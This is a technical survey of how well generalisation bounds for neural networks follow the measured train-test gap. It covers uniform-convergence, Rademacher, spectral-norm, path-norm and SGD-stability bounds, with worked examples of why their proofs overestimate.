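# How closely generalisation bounds follow the train-test gap in gradient-trained models, and why they are often loose

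## The train-test gap and what a bound on it promises

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Such bounds belong to statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well conclusions from a finite sample apply to the source of that sample. The theory developed around small classifiers, and its standard results describe those much better than they describe neural networks trained by gradient descent. Many of these networks do nearly as well on new data as on training data, yet most of the bounds that theorists have proved for them allow a far larger gap, and in many cases any gap at all. Comparing a bound with the measured gap shows how loose it is, and the proof shows which step makes it loose.

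### Losses, gaps and training

A loss function ℓ(w, z) gives a number to the prediction that a model with weights w makes on an example z, where z consists of an input and its correct label. Higher numbers mean worse predictions. The training loss is the average over the n training examples, and the population loss is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution D. The generalisation gap is the second minus the first:

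$$R_S(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w,z_i),\qquad R(w)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\,\ell(w,z),\qquad \mathrm{gap}(w)=R(w)-R_S(w).$$

Experimenters cannot compute R(w) because they do not know D, so they average the loss over a test set of examples not used in training and report test loss minus training loss. This train-test gap is an estimate with its own sampling error.

The simplest loss for classification is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The training loss is then the training error rate, and the gap is measured in percentage points. Gradient descent cannot use this loss because its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so training usually minimises cross-entropy, which penalises a network for assigning low probability to the correct label. One network therefore has two gaps, which can differ a lot. If its mistakes on new data are few but very confident, the gap in error rate is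 small and the gap in cross-entropy is large.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a training example at random, or a small batch of them, computes the gradient of the loss there, and moves the weights a short step against it:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(w_t,z_{i_t}),$$

where η is the step size, or learning rate. An epoch is one pass through the training set. With 50,000 examples in batches of 128, that is about 390 steps. The random weights at the start owe nothing to the data, so the expected gap there is zero. It usually widens as training goes on.

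### Guarantees on average and guarantees with a stated probability

Most bounds limit the population loss to the training loss plus a complexity term, which varies between theorems. The kind of guarantee also varies. A high-probability bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, where the user chooses δ, often 0.05. A bound in expectation limits the average gap over all the training sets that could be drawn from D. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that only a high-probability guarantee applies, with its stated confidence, to the training set one actually has. Information-theoretic bounds, which depend on how much the trained weights reveal about the training data, usually limit the expected gap, as *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) notes.

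The expected gap can be zero even when the gap is large on every training set, for example +10 points on half of them and −10 on the other half. Some theorists therefore bound the expected squared gap, which also limits the average absolute gap. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2022) ranks bounds on the plain expected gap as the easiest type to prove. Even a limit on the average absolute gap gives only a weak guarantee for a single training set. If the absolute gap averages 1 point, Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most one training set in ten has an absolute gap of 10 points or more.

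PAC-Bayes bounds hold with high probability over the draw of the training set. They bound the average loss of a predictor whose weights are drawn at random from a learned distribution. The complexity term grows with the distance between that distribution and a reference distribution, called the prior. A standard version requires a bounded loss and a prior that does not depend on the training data, according to *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025).

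A bound can satisfy all these definitions and still be uninformative. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) calls an error bound vacuous when it reaches 100%, since no error rate can exceed that. *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2024) uses a lower threshold, the loss of random guessing. With ten equally common classes, random guessing has 90% error, so a bound of 95% is vacuous only under the second definition.

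### A classifier fixed in advance

The easiest case needs no theory of learning. Take a classifier that someone fixed before seeing any of 10,000 fresh labelled examples. Each example then works like the toss of a biased coin, with the true error rate as the probability of a mistake, and the observed error rate is the average of 10,000 independent tosses. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 falls short of its expectation by more than ε with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting that probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives

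$$R \;\le\; R_S+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{20{,}000}}\approx 0.012.$$

With 95% confidence, the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the observed one. A two-sided bound replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ) and comes to about 1.4 points.

The calculation uses no property of the classifier, so it is the same for ten weights as for ten billion. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, recommends this guarantee as the normal way to report test results, but in a sharper form that uses the exact binomial distribution of the number of mistakes. Even this guarantee can overestimate the error when it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the values and so must also cover cases where they vary more than they do when mistakes are rare. At an observed error of 14%, the binomial calculation gives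 a margin of about 0.6 points, half of Hoeffding's. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the 10,000 examples, the binomial bound on its true error is below 0.03%.

Examples held out for testing cannot also train the model, and Langford points out that for some problems training on them would have reduced the error from 50% to zero. Gastpar and colleagues also object that a held-out set measures the loss after the fact and gives little insight into why a method generalises. A test set already gives a small margin, but bounds computed from the training data are attempts to explain generalisation, and their looseness counts against them as explanations.

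### Choosing with the same examples

The coin-toss argument fails once the examples have helped to choose the classifier. Suppose there are two equally common classes and 1,000 classifiers that label everything by coin flip, so each has a true error of 50%. On 10,000 examples, their observed error rates scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of half a point, and about seven of the thousand fall more than 1.2 points below it by luck. The classifier with the lowest observed error will typically show about 48.4%, a gap of 1.6 points, so the 95% guarantee fails for it almost every time. The guarantee was correct for any one classifier chosen in advance, but choosing the lowest observed error picks out the rare exceptions.

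One repair is to make the guarantee hold for all the candidates at once, so that it covers whichever one the data select. Theorists call this uniform convergence. The simplest route is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Allow each of k classifiers a failure probability of δ/k, and the total stays below δ. The margin becomes

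$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples that is 2.2 points, and for a million classifiers it is 2.9, because the bound depends on the number of classifiers only through its logarithm. Langford also shows how to divide δ unequally. If a classifier received the share P before anyone saw the data, its bound contains ln(1/P) in place of ln k, so guessing well in advance which classifier will be chosen gives a tighter bound.

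Counting classifiers still gives a useless bound for a neural network. A network with 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each can take 2 to the power of 53 million settings. With 50,000 training examples, the formula limits the gap to about 19, or 1,900 percentage points. Much of this excess comes from the union bound, which adds up the probabilities that the bound fails for each classifier, as though it never failed for two at once. Networks that differ only in the last bit of one weight make the same predictions, so the bound fails for them on the same samples. In Langford's extreme case, every candidate is the same classifier, so the correct margin is the one for a single classifier.

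Rademacher complexity removes the cost of duplicates. Attach a random sign σ, +1 or −1, to each training example, and search the class H for the classifier whose mistakes line up best with the signs. The complexity is the score of the best match, averaged over signs and training sets. Let mᵢ(h) be 1 if the classifier h mislabels example i, and 0 if it does not. In the form that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives for classifiers,

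$$\mathfrak{R}_n(H)=\mathbb{E}\;\max_{h\in H}\;\frac{\left|\sigma_1 m_1(h)+\sigma_2 m_2(h)+\dots+\sigma_n m_n(h)\right|}{n},$$

and with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in H has a gap of at most

$$2\,\mathfrak{R}_n(H)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Random signs come from a step in the proof that replaces the population loss with the loss on a second, imaginary sample, then uses a coin toss for each pair of examples to assign one to each sample. If a class's mistakes can follow any such coin tosses, the class contains a classifier that does well on one sample and badly on the other, which is a generalisation gap. The complexity of a single classifier is close to zero. If the class can produce every pattern of mistakes, some member errs exactly where the sign is +1, which is half the examples on average. The complexity is then at least 1/2, so the first term of the bound is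 at least 1 and the bound is vacuous.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether real networks are in that position, until then an open question, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained ordinary networks on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes). They then repeated the training with every label replaced by a random one, keeping the images, architecture, optimiser and learning rates the same. For the runs below, they switched off data augmentation, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (randomly disabling units during training).

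| Network and data | Train accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Train accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% | 0.11% |

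When Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels, test accuracy fell to chance because there was nothing to learn, but training accuracy hardly changed and fitting took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. When only some of the labels were randomised, the networks still reached zero training error, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as that share grew. With weight decay and dropout, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels.

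A bound whose value depends only on the architecture, the number of examples and the training recipe is the same for both Inception runs on CIFAR-10, one with true labels and one with random labels. The gap on random labels is 90 points, so a bound that holds there must be at least 90 points. On the true labels, where the gap is 14 points, the same bound allows an error no better than guessing. A sharper proof can't lower this kind of bound below 90 points, because it has to cover both runs.

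The experiment tried only a few labellings, whereas Rademacher complexity averages over all of them. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. The construction projects the inputs onto a line and gives each one a hidden unit that switches on just before it. The first input activates only the first unit, so the first output weight can be chosen to produce the right label. The second output weight then corrects the output for the second input without affecting the first, and the remaining inputs are fitted in the same way. For the CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception.

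Researchers dispute how much follows for generalisation theory as a whole. The 2016 paper concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which such networks are simple. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that such measures had existed for decades. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that long predates deep learning, also fits CIFAR-10 with partly corrupted labels and still predicts reasonably well, so the behaviour is not unique to neural networks. In a later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues had proposed a test: a measure that comes out the same on natural and random labels cannot explain generalisation. Rademacher complexity fails this test, but bounds that depend on the particular function learned, through its description length or its distance from a prior, pass because a network that has memorised noise takes more bits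 to describe. Wilson cites one such bound that certifies at most 16.6% error on CIFAR-10 for a model with millions of weights.

Wilson replies convincingly that the experiment excludes bounds over everything a network can express, but not a bound for the function that training found. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes from the result that a non-trivial bound must depend on properties of the dataset other than its size, and should ideally rise with label noise. Another approach keeps uniform convergence but restricts the class to networks that SGD reaches on natural data. Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2019 that this also fails for some problems, as Gastpar and colleagues recount.

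### What it means for a bound to track the gap

Researchers who say a bound "tracks" or "predicts" generalisation may mean any of three things. The most demanding claim is that the bound is close to the gap, such as a bound of 16 points for a gap of 14. Another is that the bound rises and levels off when the gap does during a training run. The third is that, across many trained networks, those with larger bounds have larger gaps.

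A bound can easily have one of these properties without the others. A bound that equals forty times the gap at every epoch has a perfect shape, but it is vacuous once the gap exceeds 2.5 points, because its value is then above 100 points. A constant bound of 15 points is about the right size at the end of a run whose gap climbs from 0 to 14, but it doesn't follow the climb. A bound with a good shape within each run may still rank runs badly, since the factor between bound and gap may be 40 for one architecture and 4,000 for another.

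Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven properties that they want from a theory of generalisation. One is closeness to the true error. Four concern trends as the data, the number of examples, the architecture or the optimiser changes, and the other two are efficient computation and a rigorous proof. Bounds can fail on both size and trend. According to *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), existing bounds were vacuous at practical scale and mispredicted the effect of changing a network's width or depth, and some grew with the number of training examples while the actual error shrank. The doctoral thesis *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) makes it a separate criterion that a bound, however large, should fall with more data at the same rate as the observed gap.

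Different kinds of evidence test different senses in which a bound can follow the gap. A certificate, meaning a bound evaluated in full for one trained network, shows how close the bound is to the gap in size for that network, but not whether the two have the same shape over training unless it is recomputed during training. Curves over epochs are evidence about shape. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) is an early example. It trains networks with a noisy variant of SGD on 5,000 images, with 0, 25, 50 or 75% of the labels altered, and plots the bound and the gap in separate panels. Separate panels make it easy to see whether the curves bend together but hard to see how far apart they are. Sweeps over many networks are usually summarised by a rank correlation, which ignores size, so multiplying every bound by a million would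 not change it. A solved example, in which the gap has an exact formula, allows all three comparisons, but for a model much simpler than the networks people use. The derivation of a bound provides no measurements, but only the derivation shows which inequality made the bound loose.

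## Lipschitz and norm-based bounds, and where their proofs overestimate

Because networks can fit random labels, a bound that covers every function a network can express is vacuous. Norm-based bounds cover only networks whose weights stay below a certain size, however many weights they have. Peter Bartlett argued in 1996 that the size of the weights matters more for generalisation than the size of the network. Small weights keep a network's input Lipschitz constant small. This constant is the most the output can change per unit change in the input, so a network with a small constant cannot confidently give two similar images different labels.

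The Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix A is the spectral norm of A, the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a constant of 1. If one function at most doubles distances and the next at most triples them, together they increase distances at most sixfold. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove the general case in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper limit on the input Lipschitz constant of a whole ReLU network.

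### The spectral margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, turned this product into a generalisation bound. Their network has L weight matrices A₁ to A_L, each followed by a fixed activation function with Lipschitz constant ρᵢ, and it chooses the label with the highest output. The margin of an example is the correct label's output minus the highest wrong one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such network and every γ > 0 satisfy

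$$\Pr[\text{error}]\;\le\;\widehat R_\gamma+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\,R_A}{\gamma\,n}\,\ln W+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

$$R_A=\Big(\rho_1\|A_1\|_\sigma\cdots\rho_L\|A_L\|_\sigma\Big)\Big(r_1^{2/3}+\dots+r_L^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2},\qquad r_i=\frac{\|(A_i-M_i)^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}.$$

The left side is the population error rate. On the right, R̂_γ is the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less, which is at least the training error. ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs. If every input has length 1, it equals √n, so dividing it by n gives 1/√n. W is the size of the largest layer, counting the input as a layer, and Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors.

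The first bracket of R_A is the product of spectral norms, written ‖·‖_σ. The second is a correction factor that measures how far each layer is from a reference matrix Mᵢ, which the user fixes before seeing the data. Mᵢ can be zero, the initial weights or, for residual networks, the identity. The (2,1) norm measures the distance of each unit's incoming weights from those in Mᵢ and sums these distances over the layer.

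Norm-based bounds must divide by the margin because the scale of the outputs is arbitrary. Doubling the last weight matrix doubles the product of weight norms and every margin, but it changes neither the predictions nor the ratio of product to margin.

### How the proof reaches the product

The proof replaces an infinite class of networks with a finite list, called a cover. The class contains every network whose spectral norms are at most sᵢ and whose distances from the reference matrices are at most bᵢ. On the training inputs, the outputs of each network in the class are within a distance ε of the outputs of some network on the list. The logarithm of the list's length then takes the place of ln k in the bound for k classifiers.

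For one layer, the list comes from random sampling. Any weight matrix is a weighted sum of matrices with one non-zero entry each. If we draw k of these at random in proportion to their weights and average them, the expected squared error on inputs X is at most ‖X‖₂²b²/k. So when k = ‖X‖₂²b²/ε², some set of draws has an error of at most ε. For a d by m weight matrix, each draw has 2dm possible results, one for each entry and sign, so a list of (2dm)ᵏ matrices is long enough.

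The next step passes the error through the later layers. Let εᵢ be the error from replacing the matrix of layer i by its nearest match on the list, and eᵢ the total error after that layer. Then

$$e_i\;\le\;\rho_i\left(\|A_i\|_\sigma\,e_{i-1}+\varepsilon_i\right).$$

In a ReLU network, an error made in the first layer can grow by a factor of s₂s₃…s_L before it reaches the output, so the first layer needs a finer list. The layers before layer i can also enlarge its input by a factor of s₁s₂…sᵢ₋₁, and a larger input needs a longer list. The length of each layer's list therefore depends on the norms of all the other layers. Bartlett and colleagues add up the logarithms of the list lengths and divide the permitted error among the layers to make this sum as small as possible, which produces the exponents 2/3 and 3/2.

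The last step converts outputs into errors. It uses a loss that is 1 for a wrong label and falls in a straight line to 0 at margin γ. This loss changes by at most 2/γ per unit change of the output, which puts γ in the denominator. Dudley's entropy integral, a standard tool that combines covers of every precision, then bounds the Rademacher complexity. For norm limits fixed in advance, the complexity term is

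$$\frac{72\,\ln(2W)\,\ln(n)}{\gamma\,n}\,\|X\|_2\,R_A,$$

with sᵢ and bᵢ in place of the measured norms. The 72 is the product of 2 from the Rademacher bound, 12 from Dudley's integral, 3/2 from the range of precisions and 2 from the margin loss. A version that holds for all norms at once has 144 and a few small additions.

### Ten layers of norm 2

Suppose a network has ten layers of spectral norm 2, a margin of 10 and 50,000 training examples with inputs of length 1. The product of the spectral norms is 1,024, and 1,024/(10 × √50,000) is about 0.46. In the table, only the norm or the depth changes.

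| Layers | Spectral norm of each layer | Product | Product ÷ (margin × √n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 357 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,024 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2,656 | 1.19 |
| 12 | 2 | 4,096 | 1.83 |
| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 469 |

Increasing every norm by 10% multiplies the bound by 2.6, and cancelling that increase takes 6.7 times as many examples. Adding two layers multiplies the bound by 4, which takes 16 times as many examples to cancel. In a real network, larger weights usually also bring larger margins, which offset part of the growth.

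The 0.46 also leaves out the other factors. With zero as the reference, each ratio in the correction factor is at least 1, because the (2,1) norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm. For ten layers, the correction factor is at least 10^(3/2), or about 32. If the largest layer has 1,000 units, the constant and the logarithms multiply the term by another 5,900. With the correction factor at its minimum of 32, the whole term is about 86,000, although the error rate it bounds cannot exceed 1.

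### Layers that stretch different directions

The product of the layers' spectral norms equals the network's true Lipschitz constant only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose that odd layers double the horizontal coordinate and halve the vertical one, and even layers do the reverse. Each layer has spectral norm 2, so the product for ten layers is 1,024. But each pair of layers cancels, so without activation functions the network returns its input unchanged and its Lipschitz constant is 1.

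Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, describe several other ways in which the product is too large. If one unit computes ReLU(1000x) and passes it to another that computes ReLU(−1000y), the product is a million, although the second unit's output is always zero. Bias terms, the constants that a layer adds before its activation function, determine the inputs at which each unit is steep. If units are steep at different inputs, their slopes never add up, but the product is the same as if they did.

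Rescaling a ReLU network's weights can also make the product arbitrarily large without changing the function. For example, one can divide a unit's incoming weights by 1,000 and multiply its outgoing weights by 1,000. Networks that make identical predictions, and so have identical train-test gaps, can therefore have very different bounds.

Kuang and colleagues tested how far rescaling could reduce the excess in a small network, with three layers of width 100 trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The plain product was 26.78. A search for the best rescaling reduced it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, and semidefinite programming, an optimisation method that needs more computation, gave 17.88 in under five minutes. All three numbers are upper limits on the true Lipschitz constant, which may be lower still. The excess in this network is mild, since earlier studies that Kuang and colleagues cite found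 the product too large by factors from 10² to more than 10²⁰.

The looseness partly comes from how networks are trained. When Kuang and colleagues added the product to the training objective as a penalty, the optimiser could lower it without changing the function much, and they argue that the product then becomes tight. They also trained MNIST networks with limits on the Lipschitz constant, a main factor of the bound, ranging from 10 to 100. Test accuracy stayed between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and limit.

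### The constant from above and below

No efficient method computes the exact input Lipschitz constant of a large network, so Khromov and Singh (2023) estimated it from above and below in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*. Their upper estimate is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. Their lower estimate uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Its spectral norm at a given input is the most the network can stretch a small change to that input. The true constant is the largest such norm over all inputs, so the largest norm over the training examples, which they use as the lower estimate, cannot exceed it.

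For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, on 200,000 ImageNet images, the upper and lower estimates of the Lipschitz constant differ by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper estimate is already around 10²⁷ before training. Khromov and Singh could compute only the lower estimate for vision transformers, because attention layers multiply inputs by each other and so have no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs.

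A gap of that size does not show which estimate is wrong, so Khromov and Singh looked for inputs that the lower estimate had missed. In ResNet18, a smaller network of the same family, they took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and blended them into a million new inputs. The norms rose by less than a factor of two. They also trained a classifier on points in a square, whose input space they could sample densely. The lower estimate was 135.8, the largest norm among a million sampled points was 144.2, and the upper estimate from the product was 389.1. The classifier was steepest near the boundary between classes, where some training points also lie.

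These checks help to separate two overestimates in the proof. Replacing the worst training example with the worst input anywhere in the square raised the estimate by 6%, and replacing that with the product multiplied it by a further 2.7. Most of the excess in that example comes from assuming that all layers stretch the same direction. In ResNet18 the search covered only blends of real images, so it cannot rule out steep regions far from the data, but the gap depends only on inputs that the distribution produces. The proof also uses the worst example where an average might be enough, and Khromov and Singh note that the average Jacobian norm can be much smaller than the maximum.

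The ratio between the two estimates can also change during training. In a fully connected network of width 256, the lower estimate grew 63-fold and the upper one 66-fold. At width 65,536, the lower estimate grew 40-fold and the upper one only 10-fold. A bound built on the product can therefore differ from the network's real steepness in how it changes during training, as well as in size.

Bartlett and colleagues asked in 2017 whether an average measured on the data could replace the worst-case constants. Putting the measured Jacobian into their formula would not give a valid bound, because the Jacobian must also stay small on fresh examples and under small changes in the weights. *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (2019) gives a bound without the product of worst-case constants, using the sizes of layer outputs and Jacobians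 on the training data. It also depends on the smallest absolute value that any unit takes before its ReLU. A unit close to zero can switch on or off after a tiny change in the weights, so one such unit on one example can make the bound large.

The bound in the ten-layer example would be vacuous even with the exact Lipschitz constant. Without bias terms, a zero input gives a zero output, so an input of length 1 gives an output no longer than the Lipschitz constant. A margin of 10 then requires a constant of at least 7. Replacing 1,024 with 7 reduces the bound from about 86,000 to about 590, and the remaining excess comes from the correction factor, the constants and the logarithms.

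### One margin and a class that is too large

The bound uses one value of γ for all examples. Suppose that 90% of the training examples have a margin of 40 and the rest a margin of 5. With γ just under 40, the bound counts a tenth of the examples as errors. With γ just under 5, it counts none, but the complexity term is eight times as large, even though most examples have much larger margins. Bartlett and colleagues avoid choosing γ in their experiments by plotting the whole distribution of margins, each divided by R_A‖X‖₂/n. Before this division, the margins of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 look similar for true and random labels. Afterwards, the margins for random labels are clearly smaller, as they should be for a harder problem. The division does not make the bound any tighter.

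The class itself is a more basic source of overestimation. The bound must hold for every network within the norm limits, including those whose layers all stretch the same direction. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if ReLU networks are restricted only by requiring the product of their layers' spectral norms to be at most r, the Rademacher complexity of the class grows at least in proportion to r. The proof needs only the linear functions in the class. Removing the product from the bound therefore requires a smaller class that excludes networks training does not reach.

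Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, measured how much smaller the function class could be by training ResNet18 under progressively tighter limits on each layer's Lipschitz constant and distance from initialisation while checking the error. The network kept its accuracy under limits far below the values that ordinary training reaches. Those values were larger for harder datasets, but roughly the same tight limits sufficed for easy and hard ones. Much of the size that enters the bound is therefore unnecessary for the task, although Graf and colleagues still describe bounds of this kind as typically vacuous.

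### Other ways to measure weights

Earlier norm-based bounds used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) explains that their proofs remove one layer at a time from the Rademacher complexity and multiply the bound by a factor for each, which again gives a product. A square matrix with 1,000 rows that stretches every direction by 2 has spectral norm 2 and Frobenius norm 63. For ten such layers, the product of the Frobenius norms is about 10¹⁸, while the product of the spectral norms is 1,024. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues, 2019) reports that the 2015 bound had a further factor of 2 to the power L, where L is the number of layers, and that a 2018 proof reduced this factor to the square root of L.

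Convolutional layers are another source of overestimation. They apply the same small filter at every position of an image, so the full weight matrix contains many copies of the same few numbers, and its norm includes every copy. For 3 by 3 pixel filters on a 32 by 32 image, the analysis by Graf and colleagues implies that the (2,1) norm of the full matrix is at least 341 times that of the filters. Ledent and colleagues proved a bound that counts each filter only once.

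The path norm avoids the problem of rescaling. It is the sum, over all routes from an input to an output, of the product of the absolute weights along each route. Dividing a unit's incoming weights by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing ones by 1,000 leaves every product unchanged. *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling* (2019) shows that for several norms, including the Frobenius norm, multiplying the matrices of absolute weights before taking the norm never gives more than the product of the separate norms. It also reduces the depth factor in path-norm bounds for L layers from 2 to the power L to L to the power 3/2, or from 1,024 to about 32 for ten layers.

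The path norm uses absolute values, so it still ignores cancellation. Two routes that contribute +5 and −5 to an output add 10 to the path norm. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) extended the path norm to modern architectures and evaluated its bound for ResNet18 on ImageNet. The bound was about 30 orders of magnitude too large. Removing most of the weights reduced it by up to 13 orders, which still left it about 17 orders too large. The path norm can also vary widely with small changes to the training recipe.

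### Distance from initialisation, and results since 2025

Gradient descent often leaves the hidden weights of a wide network close to their random starting values. Those values do not depend on the data, so a bound can measure how far the weights moved and ignore their initial size. Bartlett and colleagues allow this through the reference matrices Mᵢ, but their bound still contains the product of the full spectral norms. Distance-based bounds can also depend implicitly on width, because in a layer of m units the (2,1) norm of the change can exceed its Frobenius norm by a factor of √m.

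Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine distance and path norm for networks with one hidden layer. If unit j has incoming weights wⱼ, initial weights wⱼ⁽⁰⁾ and outgoing weight vⱼ, their measure for a single output is

$$\kappa=\sum_{j=1}^{m}|v_j|\,\big\|w_j-w_j^{(0)}\big\|_2 .$$

If every outgoing weight is 1/√m and only one unit has moved, κ is √m times smaller than the Frobenius norm of the outgoing weights times that of the movement. A simple rescaling argument works only when the weights start from zero, so the proof must treat units that barely move and units that move far separately. Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity of the class with bounded Frobenius norms, which matches their upper bound for that class up to logarithmic factors.

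They trained such networks to separate the digits 1 and 7 in MNIST, with 13,007 images, and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 10,000. The MNIST networks were up to 262,144 units wide. An earlier bound in their comparison contains the term √(m/n) for inputs of length 1, which is about 4.5 at that width. Their bound stays below 1 for very wide networks. This is an advance for bounds of this family, but the bound is non-vacuous only in the weaker sense, since guessing between two equally common classes gives 50% error. The tasks are also among the easiest in each dataset, and the networks have a single hidden layer.

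For deep networks, recent work replaces the product of spectral norms with finer measurements. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses the spectra of the features, meaning how strongly the signal inside each layer extends in each direction, and proves that the resulting bound can be exponentially sharper than bounds based on the product. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) addresses the PAC-Bayes version of the spectral bound, whose proof adds random noise to the weights and bounds how far the output moves. The output is much more sensitive to noise in some weight directions than in others, and treating all directions alike lets the most sensitive ones determine the result.

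Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, used a different method to obtain numbers close to the real test loss. They multiply the Lipschitz constant of the layers after the first by the distance from each test example to its nearest training example. For training sets no larger than the number of input values, they construct weights that fit the data exactly and give every later layer a spectral norm of 1, so the product of these norms is 1 at any depth. On MNIST, with small training sets, the results were within 22% of the true test loss on average. But the distance includes the difference between the test label and the training label, so the calculation needs the labelled test set. Someone who has that set can measure the test loss directly, so the formula helps explain the loss on known examples but can't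 predict it from the training data alone.

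## Stability and gradient-norm bounds, and where their proofs overestimate

Stability bounds concern only the models that a particular algorithm produces, whereas norm-based bounds cover every network within the norm limits. Stability bounds depend on algorithmic stability, which is how little the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. If the change is always small, no single example has much influence, so the model cannot do much better on its training examples than on fresh ones.

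Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, proved a bound of this kind for SGD. They call an algorithm ε-uniformly stable if, for any training set, replacing one training example changes the trained model's expected loss on any example by at most ε. The expectation is over the random order in which SGD uses the data.

Uniform stability bounds the expected generalisation gap by comparing a model trained on a set S with one trained on S after a fresh example z′ replaces one of its examples. The first model was not trained on z′, so its loss on z′ is, on average, the population loss. The second was, so its loss on z′ is, on average, the training loss. The expected gap therefore equals the average difference between these two losses, which uniform stability limits to ε. This equality is exact, so the bound overestimates the gap only because ε is the largest difference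 over all training sets and examples, while the gap is an average.

### Two runs that differ in one example

Suppose SGD runs twice with batch size 1, from the same initial weights and in the same order, on two training sets that differ in a single example. Let δ_t be the distance between the two weight vectors after t steps, so δ₀ = 0. Here L is the parameter Lipschitz constant, not the number of layers as in the spectral bound. It is the largest norm that the gradient of one example's loss can have anywhere in the allowed weight space.

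With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both training sets contain. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and β-smooth, and the step size η is at most 2/β, such a step never moves the two weight vectors further apart. For example, with the loss βw²/2, one step multiplies the distance by |1 − ηβ|, which is at most 1 exactly when η ≤ 2/β.

With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most ηL. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, which adds 2ηL to the distance. On average, therefore,

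$$\mathbb{E}\,\delta_{t+1}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\,\delta_t+\frac{2\eta_t L}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\delta_T\;\le\;\frac{2L}{n}\left(\eta_1+\dots+\eta_T\right).$$

The loss on any example changes by at most L per unit of distance between weights. Multiplying by L gives the convex result:

$$\text{expected gap}\;\le\;\frac{2L^2}{n}\left(\eta_1+\dots+\eta_T\right).$$

This proof overestimates at several steps. It assumes that the update on the differing example has the largest possible gradient in both runs, and that the two gradients point in opposite directions. It adds each new separation to the old one in full, although in many dimensions two unrelated movements are nearly perpendicular, and partly independent movements add up more slowly. It also assumes that steps on shared examples never bring the runs closer together. Finally, it converts distance to loss by again using the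 steepest gradient anywhere, in the direction that separates the runs.

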